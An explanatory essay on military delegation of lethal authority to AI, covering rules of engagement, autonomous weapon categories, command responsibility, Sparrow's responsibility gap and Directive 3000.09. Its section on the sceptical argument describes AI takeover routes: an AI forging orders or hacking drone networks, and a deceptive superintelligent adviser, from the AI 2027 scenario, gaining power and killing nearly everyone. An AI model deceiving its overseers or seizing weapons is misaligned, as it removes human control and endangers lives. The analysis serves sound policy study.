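# Why Militaries Resist Giving Authority to AI, and Whether That Resistance Would Last in War

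## What it means for a military to give authority to a machine

Authority to use force is the recognised right, under law and orders, to decide that a military will attack a target. In modern armed forces, people hold that right, and it passes from a head of government or defence minister through generals and captains to whoever fires the weapon. Machines have long done related work, such as tracking aircraft and steering missiles, and a few weapons can already pick their own targets. With artificial intelligence (AI), software now also sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

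How much further armed forces will go matters to the debate about catastrophic risk from AI. In some scenarios that worry researchers, an AI system with its own goals comes to command weapons, or to direct the people who command them, and by then nobody can stop it. Sceptics reply that militaries are about the last institutions that would let this happen. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how soldiers get permission to use force, because "giving authority to a machine" can mean several different things.

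### How authority passes down a chain of command

In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense are at the top of the chain of command. Below them are the combatant commanders, senior officers who each run US forces in a region or for a particular mission, and below those are task forces and units. According to Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper for American headquarters, a combatant commander may not transfer the full command authority that the law grants, but may pass on "operational control", the power to organise forces and set their tasks, and "tactical control", which covers local movements and manoeuvres.

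Militaries grant authority to use force through orders and rules of engagement. An order assigns a task and delegates the authority needed to carry it out. Rules of engagement are directives that set the circumstances and limits within which forces may fight. They reflect political concerns as well as law. Under the rules described in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for American military lawyers, a commander may be barred from using a lawful weapon because superiors fear escalation or bad publicity.

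These rules permit force without ordering it. The official definition refers to circumstances in which US forces "will" engage, but Joint Staff J7 advises officers to read "will" as "are authorized to". Commanders and operators still decide whether to shoot, when, and with what. A simple autonomous weapon has no such discretion. It attacks whatever fits its description of a target, so permitting it to attack has the same effect as ordering it to.

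Authority also depends on what the rules allow by default. The American standing rules include two kinds of additional measures. Those reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander mostly permit weapons or tactics that are otherwise generally restricted. Those left to subordinate commanders only add restrictions. Where neither kind applies, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, commanders may generally use any weapon they have without asking. Whether a commander needs permission to use a given AI system would therefore depend on which measures, if any, cover it. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since much of the text of the standing rules is secret.

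Commanders move these decisions up and down the chain of command as a campaign changes. During the war against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first had to decide the acceptable level of risk for any strike that might kill civilians. The coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide, according to *Changing the Rules of Engagement* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The level at which a strike must be approved affects how long a crew waits. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) includes pilots' recollections of waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI, is one of the sceptics discussed below.

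A commander who delegates a decision still answers for it. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's doctrine on command, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, and the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for their use of it. Commanders can still delegate very widely. Army subordinates who lose contact with headquarters are expected to act on their own, within the purpose the commander has set out. Even when they are in contact, they should as far as possible report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

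Officers routinely let subordinates go ahead unless told to stop, but the same arrangement makes many people nervous when the subordinate is a machine. It is tolerable between officers because the commander has trained the subordinate, trusts him or her, and has reason to think they both understand what the operation is for. It is much less clear what would take the place of that training, trust and shared understanding with an AI system.

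### Three kinds of weapon

The US Defense Department sorts weapons by what the human does, with little regard for how sophisticated the machine is. The categories come from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the "fire and forget" missile as an example. A pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which then guides itself to the target.

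An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, according to the definition reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a more recent example, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly find, choose and attack a target where jamming has cut all radio contact.

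An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with somebody watching who can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is a familiar example. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile by itself, because the missile arrives too quickly for a sailor to approve each burst, but the crew can halt it. (Writers on the subject often speak instead of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which correspond roughly to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.)

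The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because a human chose the formation. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the swarm starts searching for individual vehicles that may or may not have belonged to the original formation. At some point in that search, the swarm begins selecting targets itself, although no officer decided that it should.

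### Owning, permitting, authorising and deferring

A military can own a weapon able to act alone and still have a person decide whether it attacks. The American company Anduril makes the Altius family of drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed them as needing only a supervisor, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. If so, its users have chosen to operate a weapon that could work autonomously as a semi-autonomous one.

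Permission to use the weapon is separate and conditional. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires combatant commanders to use each system in line with its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Rules of engagement can further narrow the permission for a particular campaign.

Standing authority goes further, because it is granted in advance for a class of decisions and no human approves each one. Military personnel already have some. Once the competent American authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members on sight, unless they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. Unit commanders also have a permanent right and duty to defend their units. Steckler asks whether an autonomous system could ever count as acting in "self-defence", and notes that the rules of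 engagement needed to settle this do not exist yet.

Machines have a little standing authority too. A Phalanx in automatic mode may fire on things that look like incoming missiles, close to one ship, for as long as the crew leaves it switched on. Legally, the gun itself has no authority; a commander has decided beforehand to treat its selections as his or her own. Such grants vary in how many kinds of target they cover, over how large an area, for how long, and how easily someone can take them back. A very broad grant would let a system assign targets to thousands of weapons across a whole theatre of war for months. The AI-risk debate is about grants close to that broad, and the existence of the Phalanx proves very little about it either way.

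Officers can defer to a machine's advice without anyone formally granting it authority. Formal authority belongs to whoever must sign, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgment settles the outcome. Usually one person has both. But when an officer signs for targets that software has found and ranked, and has neither the time nor the information to disagree, the officer has only formal authority and the software has effective authority. An inspector reading the paperwork would still find a human decision recorded for every strike.

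### The sceptical argument

With these terms in place, the case against worrying about militaries handing their weapons to AI runs as follows.

1. An AI could turn a military's weapons to its own ends only if it held standing authority over them.
2. Legal and organisational restraints make militaries unwilling to grant that authority.
3. Those restraints hold in an emergency.

Therefore this route to catastrophe is unlikely.

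In this argument, a restraint is any legal, organisational or cultural factor that makes a military less willing or able to give authority to a machine. The numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction that draws on scholars of military innovation. These scholars usually focus on why armed forces adopt technology slowly, and not all of them accept every step.

A little probability shows how the premises fit together. Let G be the event that a military grants an AI broad standing authority, and C the event that the AI turns the weapons to its own ends. Then

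P(C) = P(G) × P(C given G) + P(not G) × P(C given not G)

Premises 2 and 3 are that P(G) is small, in peace and in war. Premise 1 is that P(C given not G) is zero. That is a strong claim, and it doesn't depend on how militaries feel about machines, because an army could refuse every proposal for standing authority without changing P(C given not G).

There are at least two ways for it to be above zero. One is for an AI to seize control of weapons without being given authority over them. An AI that forged an order or broke into the network running a drone fleet could make the weapons fire, even though it would lack the legal standing and recognition that authority requires. The Pentagon already worries about human intruders, and the directive calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms to keep "unauthorized parties" from interfering with these weapons. The sceptic can partly answer that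 reluctance to automate also leaves less to seize, since a hacker can do little with a howitzer that needs a crew to load and aim it. But this helps less with every networked drone a military buys, including those it flies strictly under human approval.

The other way is influence through advice. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, American leaders rely on a superintelligent AI that is deceiving them. They fear losing a race with China, so they let it direct a rapid build-up of industry and arms. Much of its power comes from being the adviser everyone trusts, well before it needs to disobey. It eventually kills nearly everyone, mainly with a biological weapon. Even if every premise of the sceptical argument is true, the argument rules out only one route to such an outcome.

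Premise 2 has better support. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of information technology in war, argues that as machines make prediction easier, data and human judgment become more valuable. He traces the popular fear of giving machines authority to Cold War films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, in which people give a computer the authority to start a nuclear war. He objects that such stories rest on the assumption that a machine can simply replace a human decision-maker. In his view, full automation is feasible where people can specify the decision in advance ("if X then Y") and have plenty of data for recognising X. These conditions are met more often in commerce than in war, because wars are rare, chaotic and full of people trying to deceive you.

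Lindsay's historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them. Lindsay's criterion also suggests why the Phalanx was acceptable, because its task is narrow and a navy can test it by firing practice targets at it.

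Lindsay mostly argues that machines would be bad at the job, and only secondly that officers would refuse to give it to them. If better performance is enough to change officers' minds, the restraint weakens as AI improves. Some of that has happened since Lindsay wrote. He judged AI to be of little use outside tightly constrained problems, but by 2026, according to Steckler, the US military had built general-purpose language models into the software it used for targeting in Iran. Lindsay's point about scarce and deceptive wartime data has held up better. Steckler reports that drones still struggle to tell a combatant from a civilian, or a working vehicle from a wreck.

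Premise 2 could also fail without anyone making a dramatic decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions by replacing humans with AI in many steps, each sensible on its own. Governments have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over them. As AI takes over those roles, citizens lose that influence, even without a coup or an AI plotting one. Similarly, a military might refuse to grant broad standing authority in a single step, yet end up granting it by gradually widening narrow grants. To answer this, a sceptic needs restraints that limit the total authority granted, because objecting to each large step would not stop a series of small ones.

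Steckler supports premise 3 less firmly than one might expect. He finds it hard to foresee a near future in which military leaders lose their authority to approve the use of force, but he also expects total war with an equally strong adversary to reduce most of the barriers he describes. Political obstacles would be among the first to go, bureaucracy would speed up, and military culture would change once soldiers saw the consequences of keeping old methods. He thinks a conflict much larger and faster than any so far, with few troops in the line of fire, could also change the calculation about human approval. The barriers he expects to remain are largely technical and industrial, such as shortages of batteries, rare earths and chips, and the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing forces. Such shortages limit how many autonomous weapons a country can field much more than they limit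 how freely it uses them.

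## Commanders' accountability under the law of armed conflict

Fear of a trial might limit how freely commanders use the autonomous weapons they have. A commander who expects to be held responsible for whatever the weapon hits has a personal reason to have a human choose its targets. How much this supports the sceptical argument depends on what the law holds commanders responsible for and how often they are punished.

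Most of the relevant rules appear in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. Britain and Australia are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### What a commander owes in an attack

The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry that the enemy has borrowed to move soldiers qualifies only while it is moving them. People can change status even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound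 immediately gains protection from attack.

The rule of proportionality forbids a commander to attack a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander makes this comparison before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Under the duty of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that they were wrong.

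All this is much harder with an autonomous weapon, because the person who launches it usually doesn't know what it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict worldwide, addresses this problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It concludes that because no human chooses the target after activation, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under tight limits. It wants a treaty that would restrict such weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, keep them away from civilians, and ban their use against people. It also thinks a weapon whose behaviour changes through machine learning after launch is probably already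 unlawful, because using one is like firing blind.

The American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher were more permissive in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They doubted that machines would soon be able to weigh military advantage, but argued that people could do so beforehand and set a limit on civilian deaths for the machine to apply. For example, the weapon could attack a tank only if the expected civilian deaths were no more than one, a limit they thought generally reasonable in intense fighting. In a quieter period, when one tank matters less, the commander would lower the limit or not use the weapon. They noted that the law requires attackers only to act reasonably, and that human soldiers also rely on plenty of guesswork in these judgments.

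On both views, the person who activates the weapon makes the legal judgment, and that judgment gets harder to defend the longer the weapon runs. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of planners who have studied a neighbourhood's daily routines, which may have changed by the time the weapon strikes. A commander who let an AI system choose targets across a whole theatre for months could predict very little of what it would attack. So the law, at least on paper, is strictest about the kind of grant of authority that matters most in the AI-risk debate.

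### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts these reviews as a matter of policy. For autonomous weapons, its lawyers conduct one review before formal development and another before the weapon enters service. They ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its design would cause needless injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective.

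A weapon can pass this review and still be easy to misuse, because the lawyers assess its normal, intended use. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. A drone that reliably recognises radars would probably pass, even though a careless officer could later release it over a market. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that the review requirement would impede autonomous weapons as a class.

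Software adds another difficulty, because the reviewed version may soon be changed or replaced. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes something similar for decision-support systems, the software that recommends targets. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to legal review when it acquires a system, but lawyers still disagree about whether an updated or replaced AI model needs another review. If no new review is needed, software with effective authority over targets could change several times after its first review without a lawyer looking at it again.

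### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for crimes that subordinates commit. The modern doctrine goes back to the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who led Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, and in December 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control them. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known about them. Yamashita argued that the American advance had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in February 1946, holding that commanders have a duty to take the measures within their power to protect prisoners and civilians. American authorities hanged him later that month.

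Later treaties specified what the commander must have known. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors remain liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have told them, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 deals with their everyday duties, which Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* summarises as teaching the troops the law, preventing breaches and punishing them. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers a commander who "should have known". Taken together, these texts require a prosecutor to prove roughly the following:

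1. The commander had effective control over subordinates.
2. The subordinates committed a crime or were about to.
3. The commander knew, or should have known.
4. The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.
5. Under the Rome Statute, the crime also resulted from a failure to exercise control properly.

A commander who can recall an autonomous weapon has effective control of it in the ordinary sense. If the enemy jams the link, the commander is in a position like Yamashita's, responsible for a force that cannot receive orders. But the treaties refer to forces, subordinates and "persons under their control", and a drone is none of these.

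The requirement that a subordinate has committed a crime is harder to meet. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, and present weapons have none that a court would recognise. If a weapon kills surrendering soldiers, it has therefore committed no crime for which its commander could be held responsible.

The knowledge requirement is a little easier to apply to AI weapons. A commander could learn from test results or earlier accidents that a weapon confuses buses with troop carriers. But if tests show that the weapon errs in 2% of cases, the commander knows that it will make mistakes but not which particular ones. It is unclear how high the error rate must be before a court would find that the commander "should have known".

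Only the first half of the duty to prevent or punish can apply to an AI weapon. A commander can prevent further harm by switching the weapon off, grounding the rest of the fleet and sending the software back to its maker, but cannot punish the weapon. The last element, causation, can be met, since poor control of a machine can plainly lead to deaths, but proving it does little for a prosecutor without an underlying crime.

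Command responsibility still applies when the superior and the subordinate are both human. A colonel who knows that a captain is about to release an autonomous weapon unlawfully over a crowded town, and lets it happen, can be liable for the captain's crime. Article 28 also applies "in addition to other grounds" of responsibility, so a court can try the person who launched the weapon for their own conduct. Schmitt and Thurnher regard this direct liability as the main answer to the question of accountability. In their view, an operator who uses a weapon where civilians and combatants mix, knowing that it cannot tell them apart, has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as has any superior who ordered the attack.

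They are too confident that existing war-crimes law will lead to accountability for any recklessness. By default, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which for consequences means that the accused must at least have been aware that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. Kolomeitz (2023) writes of the "banishment of recklessness" from the statute. However, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for wilful attacks on civilians, and American military law punishes killing by culpable negligence and even simple negligence in performing a duty. Whether a reckless launch is a crime could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

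### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the trouble lies deeper than the wording of treaties. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Since a human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, Sparrow asks whom a court should try. His argument goes like this:

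1. To fight justly, a side must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. The more it learns for itself, the less they could have predicted or controlled its choices anyway.
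4. The officer is not responsible, because orders influence a truly autonomous machine without determining what it does.
5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, punishment requires suffering, and the machine cannot suffer in the relevant way.
6. Therefore nobody is justly responsible, and using the weapon is unethical.

The premise that someone must be answerable for deaths in war rests partly on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who decided to kill them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because war-crimes law cannot be enforced if there is nobody to prosecute.

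On premise 5, Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages or locking it up would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that should trouble us if we later found it innocent. A robot capable of such suffering would be a moral person. Sending it to die would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would remove the main reason for using robots. He compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

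Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible when today's weapons hit the wrong target, just as they are when they fire long-range artillery knowing that a shell may land off target. He means something much stronger by autonomy than Directive 3000.09 does. It would be odd to claim that a Phalanx creates a responsibility gap, though the directive counts it as autonomous. An AI that plans operations, learns as it goes and chooses its own means would be much closer to Sparrow's robot, and scenarios of AI catastrophe involve that sort of system.

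The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* rejects the assumption behind premise 4. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes the manual as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel. The manual says that distinction and proportionality impose duties on people. It says the law does not require a weapon to make legal judgments, even if the weapon can select targets, and that a person who cannot use the weapon lawfully must not use it. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it, and that this person is responsible for the result. They would not hold the designers responsible unless the designers built the system to commit war crimes.

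Lukas Filler makes the same point from naval practice in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a Defense Department study centre in Hawaii. If negligence causes a collision while a ship's captain is asleep, the navy still relieves the captain of command, because the captain was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without constant supervision. Filler concludes that any accountability gap around military AI is the institution's choice. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) argues on philosophical grounds that there are "no killer robots, just us".

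These replies show that Sparrow infers too quickly that an officer who did not control the machine is not responsible. People are often responsible for releasing things they cannot control. Sparrow can answer that the officer is then responsible for a reckless release, which is a lesser wrong than murdering prisoners. That seems right, but it leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than he claimed, because someone is still held responsible, though perhaps for much less than the deaths deserve. A government could narrow the gap further by having a senior official accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, but that official would sometimes be punished for events he or she did not cause.

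Another response to the accountability problem is to require a person to approve each attack. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose that humans immediately evaluate and approve any AI function that designates or engages targets, and accept that this would cause some delay. Sparrow had already considered such rules and expected them to work only in the short to medium term, because battles would become too fast for human approval and the radio links it needs would be obvious targets.

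The sceptics about AI takeover need Sparrow to be wrong. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, its commander has less to fear from using it. Liability restrains commanders only if the *Manual* is right that they are responsible for the weapon's actions, and if someone enforces that responsibility.

### Whether liability makes commanders refuse

Two American airstrikes suggest how enforcement works when the error is honest. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system pointed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in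 a hurry without the list loaded.

The military's investigation, released in April 2016, concluded that some of those involved had violated both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led US Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital.

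Punishment was lighter still after the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State, but he worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone.

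People made the fatal choices in both cases, so neither directly tests a commander's liability for an autonomous weapon. But a machine's mistake would usually look like an honest error by the commander, and honest errors did not lead to trials in these cases. An autonomous weapon might even reduce the risk of punishment. In Kunduz, investigators could list individual mistakes made in the cockpit and at headquarters. With fewer people involved at the moment of attack, there would be fewer such mistakes to find. A court could instead treat the decision to launch an unpredictable weapon as the mistake, which would increase the commander's risk, but no well-known case has settled the question.

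Two cases are also a small sample, and they leave out the strikes that never happened because someone worried about the law. Much of the law's influence probably comes through the lawyers who advise commanders before an attack, at least while political leaders leave those lawyers in their posts. Losing a command is a serious punishment for a career officer, too. Still, the cases are evidence against the simple version of the sceptic's claim, that commanders refuse to delegate because they expect to go to prison if the machine errs.

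Commanders also have a reason to give AI more authority, because they can use a machine as cover. Filler describes AI as a potential "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and confidence scores let leaders see a killing as technically authorised and no longer quite their own. If an algorithm predicts an attack with high confidence, leaders can feel that the technology required them to strike first. Filler thinks commanders remain responsible in such cases but worries that they will stop feeling responsible.

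Blame may also fall on somebody with little power over the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle a confusing emergency. The pilots received much of the public blame, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that position. The military equivalent is an operator supervising a weapon that acts too quickly for anyone to stop. A general could then grant a machine wide authority while most of the legal risk fell on a sergeant, who might well object but would have less say in the decision.

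As AI improves, the law may eventually give commanders a reason to delegate to it, and cautious lawyers could advise them to do so. Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty of precaution as forbidding the use of an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would do the job as well with less civilian harm and no serious extra risk to its operator. The same reasoning would count against the human-controlled weapon once the autonomous one is better at distinguishing civilians from combatants. Filler accepts part of this, arguing that a commander who chooses a slower and less accurate human process over a well-constrained AI also bears moral responsibility for the avoidable harm.

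### An ambulance in the second hour

Suppose a battalion commander releases a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it finds a target, over the edge of a town. It has two hours to find and destroy enemy troop carriers. After 95 minutes it hits an ambulance that had taken a side road because shelling had closed the main one. From above, the ambulance looked much like a troop carrier.

The commander's state of mind at launch matters most. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. In a close parallel, it argues that sending such a weapon after troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off. That would make the launch unlawful, but whether it was a crime depends on what the commander knew.

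| What the commander knew at launch | International criminal law | US military law |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon would hit ambulances | Probably a war crime | Possible murder charge |
| There was a serious risk, and the commander ignored it | Disputed: the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute's default rule excludes it | Possible manslaughter or dereliction of duty |
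| Nothing specific, though a careful officer would have checked | Normally no crime | Possible dereliction of duty, more likely a reprimand |
| The risk was low, after proper checks | No crime | No offence |

If the battalion commander had a video feed and saw the ambulance in time, they had a separate duty to call off the attack, and ignoring it would make their legal position much worse. The brigade commander one level up is harder to hold liable. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so if the battalion commander was merely careless and the court requires intent, there is no crime that the brigade commander should have known about. The state may still owe compensation under Article 91 of the Protocol if the launch broke the Protocol's rules.

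A court judging what was reasonable would probably look at what the commander's own military expected, and allies differ on this. In The Cove's comparison, American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the British rules on defence AI, JSP 936 of November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control". Australia was not among them and has yet to publish an operational standard of its own. All three wordings leave the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in place, but they imply different procedures, training and records. An Australian officer who uses an American system may in practice follow the standard the Americans built into it.

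The same article includes a vignette of how this might feel. At 02:47 a partner country's AI recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, puts an improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months. The article, written from the perspective of someone who has "been in the room", ends by reminding officers that they can say no. This is only a vignette, but the commander in it takes legal responsibility seriously and still approves the target the AI recommended.

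After the ambulance incident, a careful commander would probably keep using the weapon, but with tighter limits. The next flight might last twenty minutes, stay over open ground away from the hospital road, and target only radars, which are much harder to mistake for ambulances. Someone would watch a live feed and have a working abort switch, and the drone would disable itself if it lost the link. Some of the procedures that The Cove suggests for AI-recommended strikes would also apply: a second officer's approval for riskier attacks, a short list of questions from the legal officer, and a review afterwards that records which model the unit used. All of these measures take time and staff, and they would be much harder to maintain with hundreds of weapons in the air.

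## The approval rules for autonomous weapons in the United States

Officials in Washington must approve an autonomous weapon for the armed forces before a commander can set limits on it. Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy, sets out how they decide. The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, though journalists have often said it does, a mistake the Congressional Research Service corrects in its briefing for lawmakers. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

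### Which weapons the rules cover

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or any system that is not a weapon.

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to decision-support software unless it is part of a weapon, even though such software can in practice come to determine the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it runs the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

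All the weapons that the directive does cover need testing, trained operators and a legal review. Autonomous weapons also need a special review by senior officials, unless they fall into one of these exempt groups:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment (the Phalanx fits here)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment
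- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review too, as long as nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that these weapons allow the people in charge of them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot, and its senior review exists for weapons that select targets without an operator. Many people think it does require that approval, and the Pentagon has encouraged the confusion. An official cited the directive in a statement to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and said that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

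The government uses the term "judgment" more broadly and loosely. The Congressional Research Service says it covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise it hours before an attack, for example by deciding that a drone may hunt for radars in a certain valley until noon. A 2018 government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

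Under the requirement, the people using a weapon must be able to understand what it will do and what they have to do themselves, and they must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

But the directive sets no maximum time, area or number of targets. It does not require that a human be able to call the weapon back, except where the weapon's exemption depends on supervision. A weapon that could choose targets across a whole theatre for a month might meet the wording, if its commander intended that and tests showed that the weapon would comply. The word "appropriate" would not by itself decide whether the weapon was allowed, though the officials reviewing it might well refuse and the law of armed conflict would be a serious obstacle.

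### One weapon's path through the procedure

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that hunts enemy howitzers. Its crew would launch it towards an area ten kilometres by ten. The drone would search there for up to forty minutes and attack any howitzer it recognised, even if jamming had cut its radio link.

The Army must first determine which category the drone belongs to. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator selected a particular battery of guns and the drone attacked only those. But under the directive, a type of equipment does not count as a "specific target group", so a drone that searches for howitzers in general is autonomous. The exemptions for defence don't apply because the drone is attacking, and it would still need the review even if it had a second mode in which the operator chose each target.

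The drone can go through research and early design without the senior review. The Army needs approval before "formal development", which for most smaller programmes begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks. Three people must approve it: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. A working group helps them, with members drawn from their offices, the department's lawyers, its AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff.

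At this stage the three officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the drone would allow appropriate human judgment, that it would keep to its search area and time limit, and that its design and intended use account for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also check its protection against failure and tampering, the plans for testing it and for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review. For the howitzer hunter, the hardest question would probably be what it does if the link goes down, since nobody could then correct a mistake. The Army might promise that the drone will fly home or crash itself in an empty field when its forty minutes are up.

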